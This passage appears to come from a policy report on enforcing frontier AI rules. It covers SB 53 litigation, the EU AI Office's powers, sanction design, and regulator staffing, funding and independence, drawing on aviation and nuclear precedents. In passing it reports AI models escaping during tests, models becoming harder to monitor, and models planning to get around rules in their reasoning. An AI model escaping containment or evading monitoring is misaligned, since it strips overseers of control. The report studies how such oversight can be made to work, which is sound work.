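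Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

To punish OpenAI, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading was right. If the court preferred OpenAI's reading, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI itself cannot measure reliably. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would help OpenAI defend its public claim to have complied, but it does not cover a breach of the framework itself.

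It is also unclear who should benefit when a safety framework is ambiguous. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. A safety framework resembles both, since the developer writes it and the state can fine the developer for breaking it. The contract rule seems fairer, because only the developer could have made the text clearer. Legislators could write that rule into law and require developers to publish any new interpretation of their framework before releasing a model that depends on it.

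Without such a rule, vague wording saves a company money. In the earlier example, officials had a 50% chance of winning their case. If a vague framework cut this to 25%, the overall chance of a fine would fall from 30% to 15%, and the fine needed to deter the developer would double to about $1.33 billion, more than even Europe's maximum of $900 million.

In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. The actions it has announced since then, including the November lawsuit, centre on the Hugging Face attack. It opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

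A trial with expert witnesses over the meaning of a developer's framework could easily cost the state more than the maximum fine of $1 million, so the state has little financial reason to pursue one. A ruling would still be valuable, because every other developer would learn how precisely it has to follow its own framework.

### How far Europe has gone

The European Commission has stronger powers than California, but it has used only the mildest of them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, and that it can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

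| Power | What the Commission can do | Used on OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | Yes |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself, or appoint experts to do so | No |
| Corrective order | Require the company to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk | No |
| Market restriction | Restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it | No |
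| Fine | Charge up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

Reports differ on when the Commission's requests for information began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal ones to 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in Europe, so it would have seen the process closely. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported that the Commission first used its powers that week, in requests about security, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. Other reports say OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in October. Most likely, the Commission sent general questions to many developers in August and more specific ones about the summer's break-ins later.

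The Commission sent the questions about the break-ins after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November it sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

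Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

A fine is far from certain, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the act covers that. Like the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework, this doubt lowers the chance that officials would win, and so weakens the threat of a $900 million fine.

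Several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it, for example about computing power and test results. This second demand may be more urgent, because an information request is a weak tool if officials cannot check the answers.

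### The pyramid of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a company refuses to cooperate. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with persuasion. Warning letters, civil fines and criminal penalties come next, and suspending or revoking the company's licence is at the top. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures.

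Persuasion works better when a company knows that penalties could follow. Companies could easily ignore a regulator that only used persuasion, but if it punished every mistake, they would learn to hide their mistakes.

Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with a single drastic sanction may be unable to use it except in the most extraordinary cases. Removing a widely used AI model would be such a sanction. If hospitals, banks and software companies depend on the model, removing it would hurt them immediately, while the harm that its removal prevents may be uncertain. The developer would know that officials would hesitate to order the removal.

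Suppose that losing the European market would cost the developer $10 billion, but its executives see only a 1% chance that officials would impose that penalty. The expected cost is $100 million, half of what the developer would gain by releasing early. A $900 million fine that the developer has a 30% chance of paying has an expected cost of $270 million, so it deters more even though it is less than a tenth as severe.

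Governments sometimes impose drastic sanctions. The United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, but officials later lifted them, which suggests that such sanctions are hard to sustain even for a government willing to impose them.

A regulator therefore needs sanctions stronger than a letter but weaker than a ban. It could stop the developer from signing up new customers until the filters were ready, or order it to switch off only the model's hacking abilities. Europe's power to restrict a model's sale seems broad enough to allow measures like these. SB 53 gives California only the $1 million fine, which is probably why the state used its consumer protection and nuisance laws to ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

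Daily fines are another possibility, and a company can hardly hide that it is still selling a model to the public. The $1 million daily minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would total $42 million over the six weeks. But even if the company were certain to pay, the fine would have to be about $4.8 million a day to cancel the $200 million gain.

The pyramid suits AI less well because it depends on a company's first offence being survivable and on the regulator having time to respond. The Commission had not opened a formal investigation more than three months after its first requests, and the developer in the example needs only six weeks to finish its filters. A fine imposed years later can still deter the next company, but an order to restrict the model is useful only if it comes before the damage. For the most dangerous models, officials should therefore be able to start near the top of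 the pyramid and move down once the developer has shown that its safeguards work.

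## What staff, money and independence a regulator would need

An order to restrict a model prevents damage only if officials can test the model within days and defend the order in court. The European Commission can legally issue such an order, but its evaluation unit had only 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Six jobs for a regulator

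In the earlier example, a developer's filters against cyberattacks need six more weeks. A regulator would have to do six jobs to handle that case from start to finish.

| Office | What it would do about the filters | Whom it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Set the pass mark for filters and revise it | Researchers, statisticians |
| Technical testing | Try to get harmful answers past the filters | Engineers, hackers, a large computing budget |
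| Inspection | Check that the model on sale is the one that passed | Auditors with access to logs and staff |
| Incident response | Take reports at any hour and warn likely victims | Security analysts |
| Investigation and prosecution | Establish who knew what, and bring a case | Investigators, lawyers |
| Appeals | Decide whether the testers were wrong | Judges with technical advisers |

A small regulator could give several of these jobs to one team, but it should keep investigation separate from advice. If a tester tells a developer that its filter design is sound and hackers later get past the filters, that tester would have a reason to overlook the bad advice when investigating the attack. In 1974, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, fully independent of the Transportation Department, so the board can blame the department's aviation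 regulator as well as the airline.

An agency that promotes an industry has a conflict of interest in regulating it. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. The Minerals Management Service collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety until the government divided the agency after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010.

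The main AI bodies still combine oversight with promotion of the industry. CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed CAISSI, evaluates American models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is also industry's main contact in government and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The European Commission's AI Office has units for safety and compliance and others that promote AI research and innovation.

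Advice from a regulator is still useful. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven American security regimes for the research organisation RAND, found that auditors often help companies understand the rules and close gaps before anyone exploits them. A regulator can keep this benefit if its investigators and advisers report to different managers.

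### The staff and money available now

| Body | Staff and money | Powers over frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Can demand documents, test models, restrict sales and fine |
| CAISI | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Tests by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; about eight times CAISI's annual allocation | Tests by agreement |
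| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | SB 53 sets no minimum number of AI specialists | The Office receives reports; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Can write reporting rules and receive incident reports |

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the AI Office's total staff at 140. The office's safety and compliance units together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring them to about 110, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

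Britain has the most technical capacity. Its institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the technology ministry. But Britain has no law equivalent to California's SB 53 to enforce. SB 53 gives California no testing staff of its own, so the state will depend heavily on what developers report.

CAISI has problems besides its budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan to move three senior officials there.

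Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more influence and money. It could also help officials act quickly, since a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. But the White House wants American companies to win the race with China, so outsiders need to see the test results to know whether that aim has affected the results.

The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it. A limited version, with basic tests and standards, would cost $26 million. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 on average, including overheads, then adds 10% for other costs and 18% of the resulting total for contractors and computing. On those assumptions, $84 million would pay for about 185 people, and CAISI's current $10 million for about 22.

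IFP's method allows about $5.7 million a year for computing, which could turn out to be too little. Britain's institute has warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A regulator that can afford only a short hacking test may approve a model without discovering much stronger hacking abilities that a rich attacker could bring out.

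Other American regulators have been overwhelmed in this way. Mitch and colleagues report that the office protecting health records covers more than a million organisations and at one point had only 60 investigators. When the federal programme that approves cloud services fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services. An AI regulator with a veto and too few testers would face similar pressure to let models through.

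### RAND's four designs

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a working regime needs an organisation with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. The EU has some of each, though its organisation is thinly staffed. California has requirements and a small fine but few ways to verify compliance. CAISI has expertise but cannot compel anyone to do anything.

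The RAND study is about securing models against theft, misuse and tampering, a narrower aim than preventing every kind of catastrophe. It outlines three compliance regimes and a fourth option that relies on self-regulation.

| Design | Cost | Speed | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards, run by an enlarged CAISI | Highest for developers; needs a new public staff | Slow to start, because Congress has to pass a law | Strong; a five-member board takes the major decisions |
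| Authorisation for developers that sell to the government | Moderate | Faster, because the White House can change purchasing rules without a new law | Fairly strong, but a developer can give up government sales |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Low for the state; developers shape the requirements | Can start once enough developers agree | Weak, because members can leave |
| Self-regulation with government help | Lowest | Can start immediately | None; each developer chooses its own practices |

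Mitch and colleagues rate the designs by security, likely compliance and burden on industry. They expect the government-enforced regime to achieve the most security and impose the largest burden. The president would appoint its board, subject to Senate confirmation. That protects the board from developers more than from the president, who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

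Under that design, a developer would have 30 days to correct a critical security failure and 90 days for a moderate one. If officials classed the unfinished filters as critical, the developer's six-week schedule would run 12 days past the deadline. The regulator could extend the deadline, fine the company or suspend the model.

The study is better evidence on what makes a regime fail than on which design is safest. Its case studies had too little public data on security to show which approach worked best, and it included interviews with few current employees of AI companies. However, it found that relying on companies to assess themselves was not enough. When the health department and the Pentagon audited organisations that had assessed themselves, both found basic protections missing.

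Using federal purchasing rules to regulate AI developers looks like a good first step for the US government because it could set binding requirements for its suppliers without waiting for Congress. The rules would not reach a developer that can do without federal contracts, so they cannot replace a law for the most dangerous models.

### Who should pay the regulator

A regulator funded by the legislature does not depend on the companies it supervises, but it does depend on politicians, who can cut its budget without changing the law. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, lost nearly a third of its workforce after Trump took office. Congress can also let a programme lapse, as it did in 2023, when CISA lost the power to enforce security rules at chemical plants.

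A House committee advanced a bill in June to write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). If passed, the bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

Industry fees, which fund FINRA, are steadier but give companies another kind of influence. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the American savings banks it supervised. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to it from another regulator in 2007. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had supplied up to 15% of the office's revenue. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. If a dozen AI developers split a regulator's budget equally, each would pay about 8% of it. If fees were based on revenue, the largest developer would pay far more.

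Companies that pay fees to a regulator can also bargain over what it does in return. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the analysis.

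The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's funding model is a possible compromise. The commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend, and a plant owner cannot take its fees to another regulator. Twelve AI developers could fund an $84 million regulator by paying $7 million each, which is about 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion. The law should fix the funding formula for several years, so that neither a developer nor a new administration could easily use the budget to pressure the regulator.

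Nguyen and colleagues would tie funding to access by having each developer commit for several years both to pay and to give access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly stop doing either.

### What the aviation regulator lost sight of at Boeing

A regulator short of staff may let a company's employees do part of its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do part of its work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

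The FAA allows manufacturers to choose employees who check designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw them had just over 40 staff. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 plans.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The early version could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees each time it activated. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds, where a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Key FAA officials did not understand how much MCAS had changed, and the agency agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

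The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure at work.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020:

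- The FAA must approve each employee whom a company chooses for this work, and assign advisers who deal with them directly.
- Managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can act without the pilot's command.
- The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new feature.

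These changes did not fix the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA's head told senators that the agency had been "too hands off".

A developer may show officials a model with limited tools, then give it internet access and more computing power before release. If the officials rely on the developer's staff to report such changes, they may approve a different version from the one released. A regulator can reasonably delegate routine tests to the developer if it can repeat them. It should test dangerous new abilities itself, and any material change should cancel the earlier approval.

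### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They can go wherever the plant's employees can, and the owner may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The commission limits each posting, usually to seven years, so that inspectors do not grow too close to the people they watch.

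A resident inspector at OpenAI might have heard employees' complaints about poor monitoring, or asked why staff let a test continue after the 27 June alert. Boeing's representatives also saw problems early, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

Three resident inspectors at each of 12 developers would cost $12.6 million a year at IFP's rate of $350,000 per person. That is more than CAISI's annual allocation but very little compared with the cost of training a model. Inspectors would learn less from walking around an AI company than around a reactor, because most of the activity happens on distant computers, so they would need to read the monitoring alerts, test logs and internal safety reports themselves.

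Resident inspectors also need superiors who will act. In 2001 the commission's staff suspected dangerous cracking at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year, but then let it run until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs.

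### Secrets and changes of employer

A regulator's inspectors may learn how to build a weapon with a model and how the company trained it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose that it publish ratings of each model, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence and classify only the most dangerous details. Without such limits, officials could classify almost everything, and the public could not tell whether the regulator was doing its job.

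Some testers would therefore need security clearances, which can take many months and normally require American citizenship, a rule that excludes many AI researchers. A small cleared team could sensibly handle work involving weapons and classified intelligence while others test filters and inspect records. CAISI already leads unclassified evaluations, and the June order gives the classified hacking tests to other agencies.

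Developers also fear that an inspector will take their methods to a rival. American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization. Testing a model on the developer's computers would reduce the risk further, because the regulator would not have to store another copy of the weights. The regulator would need to keep its own records of each test so that the developer could not alter the results.

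Some movement of staff between AI developers and their regulator is unavoidable. Senior figures at Britain's AI Security Institute previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their experience helps the institute understand how developers work. But officials may go easy on a company they hope to join.

Evidence is mixed on whether regulators go easy on companies that might later hire them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The patent case is closer to AI testing, because an examiner judges a particular company's technical work and may see it as a future employer.

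For a year after leaving their jobs, senior American bank examiners may not work for a bank they supervised. AI inspectors should face at least that restriction and should not own shares in AI developers. A much longer ban on working anywhere in the industry would probably do more harm than good, since few engineers would take a job that ended their career in the industry.

### Whether the state can hire enough experts

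Opponents of a public regulator say that the best people will always work for the developers, who pay far more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office's job postings in 2025 offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, when technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn over $1 million in pay and shares. The highest salary on the ordinary American civil service scale is about $195,000.

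Europe's AI Office has problems with hiring as well as money. It hires only EU citizens, and its procedures take months, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. It still had no lead scientific adviser in September 2025, about nine months after applications closed, though it has since filled the post.

Britain has done better. Its AI Security Institute pays more than the usual civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical specialists. IFP points out that CAISI's parent agency can already pay senior scientists above the ordinary limit, so the United States could copy part of Britain's approach without a new law.

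Universities and other agencies can fill gaps more quickly by lending specialists for a year or two, though IFP considers such secondments too piecemeal to staff even its limited version of CAISI. Developers could also lend engineers to build shared testing tools, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but nobody on a developer's payroll should judge that developer's models.

Contractors can supply rare skills, such as chemistry. In October 2026 the company Scale published a test of chemical risks it had developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and Meta's models are among those the government would want to test. A regulator that uses contractors needs strict rules about who may own them, and enough experts of its own to notice a weak test.

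AI tools could save inspectors a great deal of reading. A single evaluation can produce hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning, and a tool could pick out the passages where the model seems to be planning how to get around a rule. The best tools will often come from the companies under inspection, so a regulator could use rival companies' models to check each other and have people read a random sample of what the tools did not flag.

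The best reply to the sceptics is that a regulator would oversee few companies. A regulator with 72 staff, about as many as already work in the AI Office's safety and compliance units, could assign six people to each of a dozen developers. Its staff would not need to be as expert as the developers' researchers, because testing whether a model's filters work takes less expertise than building the model.

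The sceptics have a stronger case about judging new dangers, because only a few people anywhere understand the latest models. That is a reason to make developers explain their evidence and to pay more for a few senior scientists. The US government has not yet tried very hard to hire them. IFP's version of CAISI would cost $84 million, which IFP compares to the cost of one F-35 fighter jet. The administration's budget request for 2027 was $27 million.
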